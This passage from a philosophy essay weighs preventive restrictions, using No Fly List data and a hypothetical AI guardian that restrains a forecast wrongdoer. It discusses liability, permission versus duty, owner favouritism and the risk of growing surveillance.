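Growth alone does not prove that officials abused their powers, since twelve names were probably too few for a list meant to stop hijackers. Daskal reports that a review also cut the No Fly List from over 71,000 records in July 2006 to about 34,000 by the end of 2007, though some people may have had several records. When officials re-examined 310 records after complaints between 2005 and 2007, they changed or removed about 45 percent of them. People who complain are more likely than others to be listed by mistake, but the figure still shows that checking the list was worthwhile.

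Daskal accepts that some of these restrictions are legitimate. She wants courts to treat the most severe ones like detention, and to prefer restrictions that fit the individual over rules for a whole category. An AI guardian could have similar safeguards, such as ending every restriction on a set date unless a judge renews it. These safeguards would be very important because software can easily extend a restriction from ten people to a million.

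Restrictions can also spread from one activity to another. According to a review published by Jotwell, the reasoning behind the No Fly List could support a "No Drive" list for people who have not been charged with a crime. If the state may treat flying as a privilege and withdraw it to prevent harm, it could treat driving the same way. Each new restriction may seem mild compared with prison, but a person who can neither fly nor drive has lost a great deal.

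Despite this evidence, a mild restriction on the electrician might still be justified to prevent the doctor's death. The evidence concerns how institutions use the power to impose such restrictions, and a defender of that power can respond by designing the institution better. But the forecast principle would make that harder, because if the people on a list are liable, officials owe them nothing for the inconvenience and have one less reason to keep the list short.

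### Permission and duty

Even if the guardian would not wrong the electrician by restraining him, it might still be free to leave him alone. McMahan writes that some preventive wars could be just and "perhaps even morally required", but he does not say what would make such a war required rather than permitted.

A person's liability removes an objection to harming him but does not by itself create a duty to do so. Kant thought there was a duty to kill people who deserve death, but the reason to harm someone who is merely liable has to be that it would protect other people. A stranger may often decline to fight off an attacker because he would be risking his own life. A guardian has no such excuse if its robots can restrain a man without danger to anyone and its owners installed it to protect people.

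Under the forecast principle, the guardian would nearly always have to act, because the electrician would have no complaint about being restrained and the doctor would have a very serious one if the guardian didn't restrain him. On the lesser-evil view, the guardian has a reason to hesitate, because it would be wronging an innocent man. There may then be cases in which the guardian is permitted to restrain someone but not required to. But when a million lives are at risk and the restraint is a month in a comfortable house, it is hard to believe that doing nothing would be acceptable on either view.

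Suppose the doctor sees the forecast and asks the leader to let the electrician stay, because she would rather sleep behind a locked door than have a friend lose his job. If she is the only person in danger, she can reasonably give up her claim to protection, and the guardian would no longer have a duty to her to remove him. In Marian's case, nobody could give up that claim on behalf of a million strangers.

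If the guardian were permitted but not required to act, its owners could decide which people to spare. They might restrain a rival's son on a 92 percent forecast and ignore the same forecast for their own son. A strict duty would prevent this favouritism, but it would also stop the guardian from waiting another week before restraining a frightened nineteen-year-old.

A duty to prevent predicted wrongs would also affect how hard the guardian had to look for them. If it had to act only on forecasts it had already made, its owners could avoid responsibility by having it make fewer. If it had to search for every serious wrong it could predict, it would have to collect as much information as possible about everyone. It already has a camera in every corridor of the station, but it would then have reason to watch the electrician in his room, where he spends most of the winter.
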